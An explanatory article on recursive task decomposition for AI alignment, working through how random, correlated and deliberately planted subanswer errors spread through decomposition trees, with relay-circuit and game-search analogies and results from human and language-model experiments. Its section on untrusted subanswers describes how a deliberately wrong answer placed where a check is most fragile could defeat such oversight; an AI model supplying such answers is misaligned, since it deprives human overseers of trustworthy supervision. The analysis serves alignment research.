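# How recursive task decomposition holds up when subtask answers are unreliable

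## What is recursive task decomposition, and how can a subtask answer be unreliable?

Recursive task decomposition is a way of answering a question that is too large for one worker. Someone splits the question into subtasks, and other workers split those again until the pieces are small enough to answer directly. Workers then combine the answers level by level until they have an answer to the original question. Ought, a non-profit that studied the method with human workers, gave multiplication as its easiest example. A worker can break one large product into several smaller ones and add up the results. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the method is meant to let people supervise work that no single person could judge whole. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on what happens when some of the subtask answers are wrong.

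### A tree for checking 1,000 citations

Suppose an editor receives a report with 1,000 citations and wants to know whether every source supports the sentence that cites it. She cannot read 1,000 sources, so she splits the report into 10 parts of 100 citations and gives each part to a different worker. Each worker splits their part into 10 batches of 10 and passes each batch to another worker, who splits it into single citations. At the lowest level, a worker opens one source, reads the sentence that cites it, and answers yes or no.

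The result is a *decomposition tree*. The editor's question is the *root*, and the 1,000 single checks are the *leaves*. Any question that a worker splits is the *parent* of the resulting subtasks, and the answer that a subtask returns to its parent is a *subanswer*. The tree has 1,000 leaves and 111 parents, including the root, for a total of 1,111 questions. A leaf worker's answer passes through three parents (the batch, the part and the root) before it affects the verdict.

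Workers in the tree *decompose* a question into subtasks, *solve* a leaf, or *merge* subanswers into an answer for the level above. Any of these steps can go wrong. The most obvious error is a leaf worker misreading a source. But if the editor splits the main text by page and forgets the appendix, nobody checks the appendix, and the root answer will be wrong about it even if every leaf worker is perfect. And if a worker merges nine yeses and one "partly" into a yes, the editor never learns about the "partly".

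Some mistakes also affect more of the work than others. A wrong answer at a leaf affects one citation, while a bad split of a part can spoil the check of 100. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* similarly says of its own designs that an error by the person at the top makes the overall answer wrong, and that an error in the middle does damage if the workers who read the result are not careful enough. A worker can reduce her own responsibility by passing almost everything down, but she still has to choose a sensible split and tell her parent how far to rely on the result, which takes more than a bare "yes".

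In Ought's designs, the editor can split a report she has not read by using *pointers*, which are references to data that a worker can pass on without opening. For example, she can hand each tenth of the list of citations to someone else without looking at it. This makes very large inputs manageable, but she may know very little about what she is splitting, so she can leave out parts of the report, such as an appendix.

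### Why alignment researchers wanted such trees

Training a machine-learning system on a task requires a way to tell good performance from bad. The rules provide this for a game of Go, and a person can provide it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither works, such as making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge a system that does. Waiting for results gives very slow feedback, and using a quick substitute measure, such as user satisfaction, can lead the system to satisfy users by bad means.

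OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposes getting a person's judgment in small pieces. In its network security example, the person splits "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways those attacks might interact. Further splits lead to questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The proposal assumes that people can find sensible pieces and can handle the smallest ones.

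**Factored cognition** is Ought's name for thinking that people have broken into many small, mostly independent tasks. In the version Andreas Stuhlmüller presented in May 2018, each worker gets a question, a workspace for notes, and perhaps 15 minutes. The worker can answer, take notes, or ask subquestions, which go to other people with their own workspaces. Ought wanted to record these small steps so that a model could learn to imitate them. Stuhlmüller said that it was a research question whether complex thinking can be split into small, meaningful pieces at all, and that showing it can would not by itself produce an aligned system.

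**HCH**, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised unlimited tree. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later sat on Ought's board, described it in 2016. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers questions exactly as she would if she had the machine. She is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who consults further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it was Christiano's best candidate for a precise definition of what a person would conclude with far more thought than she can actually give. The editor in the citation tree can hire 1,000 different people, whereas every position in HCH holds the same person. This matters for reliability because all the copies have the same blind spots.

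**Amplification** makes a stronger question-answerer by letting an agent delegate. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates one step of amplification with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, who each have 15 minutes of their own and whose answers arrive immediately. In the version that Christiano and colleagues proposed, a human expert H works with copies of a model X. H poses subquestions one at a time, X answers each, and after a few rounds H uses those answers to answer the original question. The subanswers only have to help somewhat for H and X together to beat X alone. But if unreliable subanswers mislead H often enough, H and X together do worse than X alone, and X has no better performance to learn from.

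**Distillation** keeps the amount of computation manageable. If every assistant has 100 assistants, the third level of the tree already contains a million. Distillation therefore trains a model to give in one step the answers that the slow amplified system produces, and copies of this faster model become the assistants in the next round. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on the suggestions, and the network then learns to predict what the search would have chosen. Go also provides an outside score, because each game has a winner. Christiano and colleagues had no such score and relied only on how H splits questions and merges answers. In their first experiments, on toy problems,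 a hand-coded algorithm took the place of H. Distillation also makes errors harder to trace, because training discards the tree. If a distilled model gives a wrong verdict on the editor's report, she has no subanswers to inspect.

### Random, question-dependent, correlated and untrusted subanswers

If the editor learns that leaf workers get 2% of citations wrong, she can expect about 20 wrong leaves in 1,000. How she should handle them depends on where the errors come from, which she can't learn from the error rate alone.

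The errors may be *random*, meaning that each worker has the same small chance of skipping a line or misreading a date on every citation, independently of the other workers. A second worker would then also be wrong on only 2% of the citations the first got wrong, so both would be wrong on about 4 citations in 10,000.

The errors may instead *depend on the question*. Perhaps 980 of the citations are easy and every worker gets them right, while the other 20 lead to a technical proof that every worker misunderstands. The average error rate is still 2%, but asking a second worker does not help, because the second worker fails on the same 20. Ought expected this kind of trouble. Stuhlmüller's example was a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, which a reader normally reaches after solving many easier ones and building up the concepts. A series of strangers with 15 minutes each has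 no such preparation, and he said he did not quite know how to replace it.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that tend to occur together. They can happen when a question is so hard that everyone who attempts it may fail, but a shared bad instruction can also cause them on easy questions. For example, if the worker in charge of a batch tells ten others that a newspaper summary counts as the source, she may get ten related mistakes on ten simple citations. When language models do the work, one likely cause is that they learned similar things from similar data.

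Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong option. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, where random picks among the wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. Accurate models also agreed more than weak ones, even when they came from different companies, so using good models from several companies does not ensure independent errors. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because two models that both reject a wrong key count as sharing an error. The researchers also had one model grade the others, and it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. A model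 that merges subanswers from similar models faces much the same problem.

Later studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models in the pool may explain some of that gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The real difference is probably smaller, because the human figures come from earlier research and an event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors in the same direction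 even without a shared flaw. Still, the editor would be unwise to treat agreement among three models as three independent confirmations.

An *untrusted subanswer* is one that a person or system may have chosen deliberately to spoil the result. Suppose the report's author invented one source and has a friend among the leaf workers, who answers honestly on every citation except that one. The error rate may be only 0.1%, but the single error is where it does the most harm. Christiano and colleagues thought that copies of a model would be easier to manage than a human team, because training aims every copy at the problem it receives and there are no politics or conflicting preferences. That is a fair point if the training worked, but with an untrusted subanswer it may not have.

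These categories overlap. For instance, an author who knows which sources every worker misreads can cite one of those sources and cause honest workers to make a mistake, without needing an accomplice among them.

### What isolation protects and what it hides

In Ought's design, a worker sees only her question, the notes in her workspace and the answers to her own subquestions. Each workspace goes to a different person for a short time, so nobody builds up their own understanding of the whole task.

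Much of this isolation is protective. The worker who checks citation 412 has not read the report's polished introduction and does not know that its author is famous. She also does not know that a colleague passed citation 411, so a mistake there cannot affect her answer. It can only move up the tree, through a merge. Stuhlmüller added that short questions and answers reduce one class of potential security vulnerabilities, and Christiano's idea of meta-execution goes further, with workers who never read a whole message. However, isolation does little against correlated errors, because two copies of a model that never communicate have still had the same training.

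When each worker sees only a piece of the report, nobody notices if that piece fits badly with the rest. Suppose citation 212 supports the claim that a trial enrolled 400 patients, and citation 871 supports the claim that the same trial enrolled 40. Both leaf workers correctly answer yes, every merge above them is correct, and the editor receives a clean verdict on a report that contradicts itself. The verdict is right, since she only asked whether the sources support the sentences, but she would surely have wanted to know about the contradiction, and one patient reader with the whole report might have spotted it. Ought described the general danger that each person acts sensibly on what she sees and does nothing that looks like a mistake up close, yet the failure goes unnoticed because nobody sees the whole.

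The editor could add subtasks that compare pieces with each other, as OpenAI did when it made the interaction between server and router attacks a separate subtask. Comparing two pieces requires only one extra question, but 1,000 citations form 499,500 pairs. She would have to guess which pairs matter, and guessing well requires some of the overview she gave up when she split the report. Ought considered another approach, a command that turns the entire tree into data for other workers to examine. Those workers would also have to examine it in small pieces, and Ought suspected that this might be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

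## How do random errors add up when every subanswer must be right, and when one is enough?

Suppose the editor's leaf workers make only random errors, and each misjudges 1% of citations. That error rate is low by most standards, but whether it is low enough for a tree of 1,000 citations depends on how the workers above merge the subanswers.

### When every subanswer must be right

Under *conjunctive combination*, the parent's answer is right only if every subanswer is right. Write ε for the chance that a given subanswer is wrong, so that it is right with probability 1 − ε. Because random errors are independent, the chances multiply. Two subanswers are both right with probability (1 − ε)², and all n are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. In every other case the parent fails, which happens with probability

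1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

The figures below are arithmetic from this formula, not measurements.

| Number of subanswers | Parent fails if ε = 1% | if ε = 0.1% | if ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 63.2% | 9.5% |

If leaf workers misjudge 1% of citations, a batch of 10 has a 9.6% chance of containing a wrong subanswer, a part of 100 has a 63.4% chance, and the whole report almost certainly contains one. The levels in between don't change these odds as long as the workers there merge correctly, since ten batches of 10 are exactly as likely to be free of errors as one batch of 100. If the editor wants at most a 1% chance of a wrong leaf answer anywhere in the report, her leaf workers can misjudge only about one citation in 100,000.

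Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula at NASA for software such as flight control, which has to respond correctly to every input. Suppose a program handles 10 inputs a second on a 10-hour flight, and its designers accept a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during the flight. The program then has to fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million billion. Testing can't practically confirm such a low rate, because a single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. The editor's problem is milder, but she would still need something like 100,000 citations with known answers to see even one error at the rate she requires.

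Ordinary computers also need every step to be right. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1958) observed in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that a single error in the components, wiring or programming of a computer of that time typically produced "complete gibberish". Engineers therefore had to make each component extremely reliable.

When every subanswer must be right, errors that occur together spoil fewer reports than independent ones. Imagine that one report in 100 has a bad instruction that makes every leaf worker wrong, and that workers make no other mistakes. Each leaf is still wrong 1% of the time, but 99 reports in 100 have no wrong leaf. However the errors are correlated, the chance of at least one is at most nε, the sum of the leaves' separate chances of error.

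### When one good subanswer is enough

Now suppose the report makes a claim without citing anything, and the editor asks ten researchers to find a source for it. One good source is enough, so this is *disjunctive combination*. If each researcher succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the rest, all ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. In general, if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability s, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This is the conjunctive formula with success in place of error, so more attempts make a success more likely, just as more citations make an error more likely in the citation check.

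The 97% is useful only if somebody can pick out the right source from the ten proposals. Suppose the editor has a checker who accepts a wrong source 5% of the time. On average, seven of the ten researchers propose a wrong source. The checker rejects all seven with probability 0.95⁷, about 70%, and so accepts at least one wrong source about 30% of the time. Checking is therefore conjunctive even though the search is disjunctive, because the checker has to be right about every wrong proposal.

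Accepting a wrong source does less harm if the editor already has a right one. Suppose she goes through the proposals in order and stops at the first one the checker accepts, and the checker never rejects a right source. Each proposal then has a 30% chance of being right and accepted, and a 3.5% chance of being wrong and accepted. Ten proposals leave her with a right source 88% of the time, a wrong one 10% of the time and nothing the remaining 2%. Asking more researchers hardly helps, because her success rate can't exceed 30/33.5, or just under 90%.

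The ceiling is much lower on harder searches. If each researcher has a 1% chance of finding the source, the editor using this checker can't get the right source more than about 17% of the time, because most of what the checker accepts is wrong. If no source exists, the checker has a more than 99% chance of accepting at least one bad proposal out of 100. More attempts are worthwhile only when the checker's false acceptance rate is small compared with the attempts' success rate.

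Correlated errors are fairly harmless when every subanswer must be right, but they hurt when one is enough. If all ten researchers search the same database, they may succeed or fail together, and then the ten have the same 30% chance of success as one. Software engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of the idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

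Seeing no joint failures in testing does not prove that versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would believe their system was a thousand times safer than it is.

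### The same tree as an AND and as an OR

Whether a decomposition merges answers with AND or OR doesn't by itself determine how fragile it is, because the same question can be put either way. "Every citation is right" is the negation of "some citation is wrong". The editor can have her workers answer "is this citation right?" and merge with AND, or have them answer "is this citation wrong?", merge with OR, and reverse the result at the root. If the workers read the same sources and make the same mistakes either way, a false yes to one question is a false no to the other, so the root verdict is wrong in exactly the same cases.

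The damage from an error depends on whether it turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes, and on how many children are truly yes. The table below shows the effect of a single mistake when a parent has two or more children and all other subanswers are right.

| Rule | Children that are truly yes | Right answer for the parent | Effect of a single false yes | Effect of a single false no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
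| AND | All | Yes | Cannot occur | Parent wrongly says no |
| AND | All but one | No | Parent wrongly says yes | None |
| AND | Fewer than that | No | None | None |
| OR | None | No | Parent wrongly says yes | Cannot occur |
| OR | Exactly one | Yes | None | Parent wrongly says no |
| OR | Two or more | Yes | None | None |

The formula 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ applies to an AND whose children are all truly yes, or an OR whose children are all truly no. In other cases, a yes-or-no tree can tolerate many errors. If 30 of the 1,000 citations are bad, the editor gets a wrong "yes" only if the workers miss all 30 and wrongly reject none of the 970 good ones. The check is much more fragile when only one citation is bad, and anyone who wanted to spoil it deliberately would look for a case like that.

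An answer can be robust and still give the editor almost no information. Suppose the workers wrongly reject 1% of good citations. If all 1,000 citations are good, the root answer is "no" over 99.99% of the time. If one is bad, the root answer is "no" slightly more often, and almost always correct, but the editor would almost certainly have received the same answer if every citation were good. The list of rejected citations would be more useful to her. It would contain about ten false alarms, and she could recheck it herself in an afternoon.

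### Trees that alternate between AND and OR

Many tasks mix the two rules. Suppose an engineer can repair a machine by either of two plans, and each plan has two steps that must both work. Let p be the chance that a worker succeeds at a single step. A plan works with probability p² and fails with probability 1 − p². Both plans fail with probability (1 − p²)², so the repair succeeds with probability

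1 − (1 − p²)²

Each step may itself be a smaller repair with two plans of two steps. The engineer then applies the formula again for each such pair of levels, using the previous result as the new p.

The formula leaves p unchanged when p = 2p² − p⁴, which is true at 0, at 1, and where p² + p = 1, at p ≈ 0.618. Each additional pair of levels makes success more likely if p is above this threshold and less likely if it is below. For example, if workers succeed at 65% of the smallest steps, they complete the whole repair 84% of the time after five rounds of splitting and 99.8% of the time after eight. If they succeed at 60% of the steps, the figures are 46% and 15%. These are calculated values, and the eight-round tree has 65,536 leaves, but they show that a difference of five percentage points on the smallest steps can determine whether the whole repair is likely to succeed.

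The threshold also depends on the order of the levels. If the engineer has two ways of doing each smallest step, so that the OR comes nearest the leaves, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.618, or about 0.382. These results again assume that people in the tree can recognise a plan that worked.

### Why unreliable relays can make a reliable circuit

Electrical engineers have used the same mathematics to remove errors. A relay is an electrically operated switch, and it can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956), Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays in the right arrangement make a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however unreliable the relays are. John von Neumann had worked on the same problem with logic gates. According to *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* (2019),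 Moore and Shannon were the first to propose building complex networks by composing smaller ones.

Two relays in series carry current only if both are closed, which is an AND. Two in parallel carry current if either is closed, which is an OR. Put two series pairs in parallel, and the four relays together conduct with probability 1 − (1 − p²)², where p is now the chance that one relay is closed. The general method is to count the combinations of closed relays that let current through. *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) gives it as the *reliability polynomial*

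h(p) = Σ Nₖ pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where m is the number of relays and Nₖ is the number of ways to get a connection with exactly k of them closed. In the four-relay circuit, two of the possible pairs connect, as do all four sets of three and the full set, so h(p) = 2p²(1 − p)² + 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴. This multiplies out to the same 2p² − p⁴ as before.

If relays do the wrong thing 10% of the time in either direction, each is closed with probability 0.9 when it should be closed and 0.1 when it should be open. The four-relay circuit then conducts 96.4% of the time when it should and 2.0% of the time when it shouldn't. Replacing each of the four relays with another four-relay circuit reduces the two error rates from 3.6% and 2.0% to 0.5% and 0.08%. Both rates fall because the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and each round of the formula moves a probability above the threshold closer to 1 and one below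 it closer to 0.

The same signal controls every relay in Moore and Shannon's circuit, so a working relay can make up for a broken one. An editor cannot get this benefit merely by arranging her tree like the circuit, because her workers answer different questions. If one worker misreads the source for citation 412, the worker on citation 413 cannot make up for the error, because her task does not cover 412.

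Suppose four workers take the relays' positions in the circuit and answer four unrelated yes-or-no questions. The true answer to each is "yes" 61.8% of the time, and the workers err 10% of the time in either direction, as the relays did. By calculation, merging their answers raises the error rate to about 14%, whereas the same arrangement cut the relays' error rate to 4% or less. To reduce errors as the relays did, the editor would have to give the same citation to several workers, for instance to take a majority vote, and the repeated answers would take more work.

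### When searching deeper makes a game program worse

Around 1980, researchers working on game-playing programs came across much the same problem. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks some number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works back to the current move. In this procedure, called *minimax*, the program takes the best value on its own turns and assumes the worst for itself on the opponent's. If every position is either a win or a loss, minimax is an alternating AND-OR tree, because the program can win on its own turn if at least one move leads to a win, and on the opponent's turn only if every move does. Searching one level deeper replaces a direct estimate with a merge of estimates from the level below, much as a worker does when she splits a question she could have answered herself.

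Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that searching deeper does not give better moves in an infinite class of game trees, contrary to what almost everybody believed. In these trees, m of the moves are right and n are wrong at every point where the choice matters. The estimates at the bottom of the search have independent errors, and the errors on won positions mirror those on lost ones. For almost every pattern of such errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n), the same as moving at random, as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game. After enough merging, all the available moves tend to receive the same value and the program has to guess among them, like the editor who gets a "no" for good and bad reports alike.

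Nau's trees were artificial, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, looked for the effect in a game that people could play. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented the game to study search efficiency. It starts with a board of squares marked 1 or 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. If it is a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau made each square a 1 with probability 0.382, the threshold for a tree with OR nearest the leaves. At any other value, the same player would have a forced win in nearly every long game. The program estimated a position's value by counting the remaining 1s.

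With 15 moves left and only one of the two available moves winning, a program that looked one move ahead chose correctly 58.8% of the time. One that looked 13 moves ahead chose correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Counting 1s gets much more accurate towards the end of the game, so the deeper searches had better estimates to work with, but they still chose worse moves. The program played perfectly only when it looked 14 moves ahead, where it could work out the result exactly. In games with seven or fewer moves left, deeper search tended to help.

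Decomposition therefore improves accuracy only if the subquestions are easier than the original question by enough to more than offset the accuracy lost when their answers are combined. If a worker splits a question into ten parts that must all be right, each subanswer needs about a tenth of the error rate of her own direct answer just to match its accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models become accurate fast enough as their subtasks shrink.

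In chess and checkers, however, programs do play better when they search deeper, and Nau wanted to know why. In chess a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas the squares in Pearl's game are independent, so one position's value doesn't help predict its neighbor's. Nau therefore kept the rules and the method of estimation but changed how the board was set up. He gave every move in the tree a random value of +1 or −1 and marked a final square 1 if the moves leading to it had a positive sum, so that positions sharing most of their history had similar values. In simulations of 3,200 such games with 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% when the program looked one move ahead to 98.1% when it looked 12 ahead.

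Other work has found more ways to remove the effect. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that in games that can end early, the effect vanishes once each position has a high enough chance of being final. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) models positions with real-number values instead of wins and losses, and finds that a suitable model of the estimation errors is enough to remove the effect. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined simulations with studies of chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. They traced the effect mainly to the number of moves per position, the similarity of neighbouring positions and the number of distinct values an estimate can take.

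These studies measured choices between moves, so they apply to the editor only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. The relay circuit is the extreme case of similar neighbours, because every relay should be in the same state. Pearl's game is the opposite extreme, and most decompositions probably lie in between. If a report has some careful chapters and some careless ones, bad citations will cluster, and a batch with five bad citations is easier to judge correctly than a batch with one. Some questions also end early, as when a worker finds that a source does not exist and can settle the matter without splitting it further. Workers who report how confident they are also give their parent more distinct values than a yes or no.

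### Sums, rankings and summaries

Many merges, such as sums, are neither an AND nor an OR. Suppose the editor wants to know how long it would take to check all 1,000 citations properly, and each leaf worker estimates the time for one. If the true average is 10 minutes and the estimates are typically off by 2 minutes in either direction, nearly all of them are wrong. But independent errors partly cancel in a sum, so the total's typical error grows only with the square root of the number of terms. The total of 10,000 minutes will typically be off by about 63 minutes, or 0.6%. A shared bias does not cancel, so if every worker guesses one minute too low, the total is 1,000 minutes short, and averaging over more workers won't reveal the bias.

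Errors in a count may not cancel even when each worker is equally likely to err on any citation. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 citations are bad and workers misjudge 1% of both the good and the bad ones. On average, they miss 0.5 bad citations and reject 9.5 good ones, because there are many more good citations to misjudge. They therefore report about 59 bad citations instead of 50. The same subanswers would still almost certainly give the editor the correct answer, "no," if the question were whether every citation is right.

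In a ranking, an error matters only if it changes an order that somebody cares about. If the editor wants the best of ten sources, swapping the seventh and eighth makes no difference. Confusing the top two does little harm if they are almost equally good. But choosing the highest score also favours sources that workers have overrated. If ten sources are equally good and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the winning score will be too high by about one and a half times the typical error. The choice does no harm in that case, but the editor will expect too much of the winner. One badly overrated source can also beat a better one, much as a single false yes can make the result of an OR wrong.

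Written summaries are harder to put into a formula because the merging worker decides what to keep. If each of the three merges in the citation tree kept one sentence in ten at random, a wrong sentence from a leaf would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the editor. But workers keep what seems important or surprising, and a misread source can easily produce the most surprising sentence in the batch. A wrong page number will probably disappear at the first merge, but a false claim that a drug doubled survival may well end up in the editor's opening paragraph. If a leaf worker instead leaves something out, such as the fact that a source has been retracted, nobody above her can put it back without opening the source again.

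## What happens when people and language models decompose tasks?

Researchers have tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes the answer more accurate, first with people and then with language models. In the experiments below, the errors are ones that people and models made on their own, not ones that researchers planted in the subanswers.

### People who each judged one step

Ought ran experiments on factored cognition with people. One, relay programming, used programming puzzles. Another, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used arguments about film reviews.

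An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim with a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. The judges never saw the review. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another saw the main claim and its subclaims, and each estimated how likely that single step was to hold. At least four people judged every step. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed, so the merge was an AND.

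Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which had 4.2 steps on average, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. So 10 of the 11 claims it accepted were true, but it rejected most of the true claims. If steps pass or fail independently, judges accepted each sound step about 81% of the time, but because every step had to pass, the method accepted only 42% of the true claims.

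These are also the most favourable figures. Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the data, and the chosen setting let a step pass only if the most sceptical judges gave it more than about 23%. When Ought instead used the median judge's estimate and required 75%, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. Different people gave very different estimates for the same step, and most tended to believe what they read. Single-step arguments reached 65% accuracy, so the experiment could not show that the extra level helped.

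To examine the mistakes, Ought used a setting between those two, which let nine false claims through and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which fits the claim. The rest of the review showed that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and this evidence was hard to condense into a short one.

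The twelve rejections of true claims had different causes. In eight of them, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially. Some true claims also rested on the tone of two whole paragraphs, which a few short quotations could not convey. Much of the loss therefore came from the decomposition rather than from the judges at the leaves. These rejections are probably better evidence about honest decomposition than the nine false acceptances, because in those nine someone deliberately argued for a falsehood.

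### How accuracy fell with depth in early language models

The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 either answered directly or rewrote the expression after each operation, working from the innermost parentheses outwards.

| Levels of nesting | Accuracy, step by step | Accuracy, direct | Malformed step-by-step answers |
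|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 46.3% |

GPT-3 did better working in steps at every depth, but its accuracy fell faster than it would with a fixed error rate per level. If GPT-3 got each level right 66% of the time, it would solve two levels 44% of the time and three levels 29% of the time. The steps got harder because each one required GPT-3 to copy out everything that remained, and with more nesting it lost track of the brackets.

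EleutherAI also tried a branching version, in which each function called the previous one twice and GPT-3 handled the splits and merges in separate prompts. Accuracy was 22.0% at the first level, 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. Errors in the prompts may partly explain the low accuracy. One of the printed merge examples works out 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38, then gives the correct total of 76. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored about 22% with or without worked solutions, barely better than guessing. The solutions often skipped ideas the problems required, such as distance being speed times time.

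Later researchers trained models to decompose instead of showing them a few examples. In *Re-Tuning*, Pasewark, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) trained two of Meta's LLaMA models to call themselves on smaller versions of a problem. To add 1234 and 5678, the model opens a new context and asks for 234 + 678, which in turn leads to 34 + 78 and then 4 + 8. The training sums had at most 15 digits, yet both models got about half of the 60-digit sums right. Models trained to write all their working in one context got none right beyond 15 digits.

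Pasewark and colleagues then sorted the smaller model's mistakes, using 20 problems of each length. In a *call error*, the model passed on the wrong subtask, so the decomposition failed. In a *compute error*, it got the smallest case wrong, or received a correct subanswer and still returned a wrong result. A *restoration error*, despite its name, is a success, because the model made one of these mistakes but still reached the right answer. All three kinds became more common as problems grew. Beyond about 30 digits, call errors dominated because the model miscopied long numbers, and it almost never recovered from them. When the task was to say whether a list contained an odd or even number of 1s, most mistakes were compute errors. Recoveries were more frequent in a third task, which asked for the numbers in a list with the highest sum, no two of them adjacent.

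The same model solved 96% of 35-digit sums and 69% of 50-digit sums. Every 50-digit sum contains a 35-digit sum, so most of the failures must have come from the 15 largest subtasks, near the root. The model solved the smallest subtasks almost perfectly, but this depended on having enough short sums in the training data. With fewer of them, it solved 73% of the 35-digit sums and none of the 50-digit ones.

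### What isolation costs

Most questions don't split into subtasks as cleanly as arithmetic does. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions. The model tested had the same base as Claude 1.3. In *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes subquestions and subanswers in one context. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that does not contain the original question.

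Chain of thought scored 86.0%, decomposition in one context 85.6%, and factored decomposition 81.8%. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning. Asking subquestions therefore lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while isolating their answers lowered it by about four more. On the science questions, factored decomposition (85.7%) scored even lower than answering without reasoning (88.0%). The model wrote some subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question, and the researchers adjusted the prompt to discourage this.

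Isolation did improve *faithfulness*, or how well the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added features to the questions that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought and by 16.0 with decomposition in one context, but by only 3.6 with factored decomposition, because a worker can't follow a suggestion it never sees. Cutting the factored reasoning short also changed the final answers more, which suggests that the model relied on it more. An editor checking the work may accept a few more errors in exchange for reasons she can trust, although a model can faithfully use a wrong subanswer.

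### When splitting beats answering directly

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, wrote this trade-off as a formula and measured its parts. Let d be the chance that a model decomposes a question correctly and m the chance that it merges the subanswers correctly. If the question has w subtasks with accuracies a₁ to a_w, the accuracy of the decomposed answer is

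A = d × m × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w

If the model answers a subtask directly, the answer is as accurate as the model is on questions of that size. If the model splits the subtask again, the same formula applied one level down gives the answer's accuracy.

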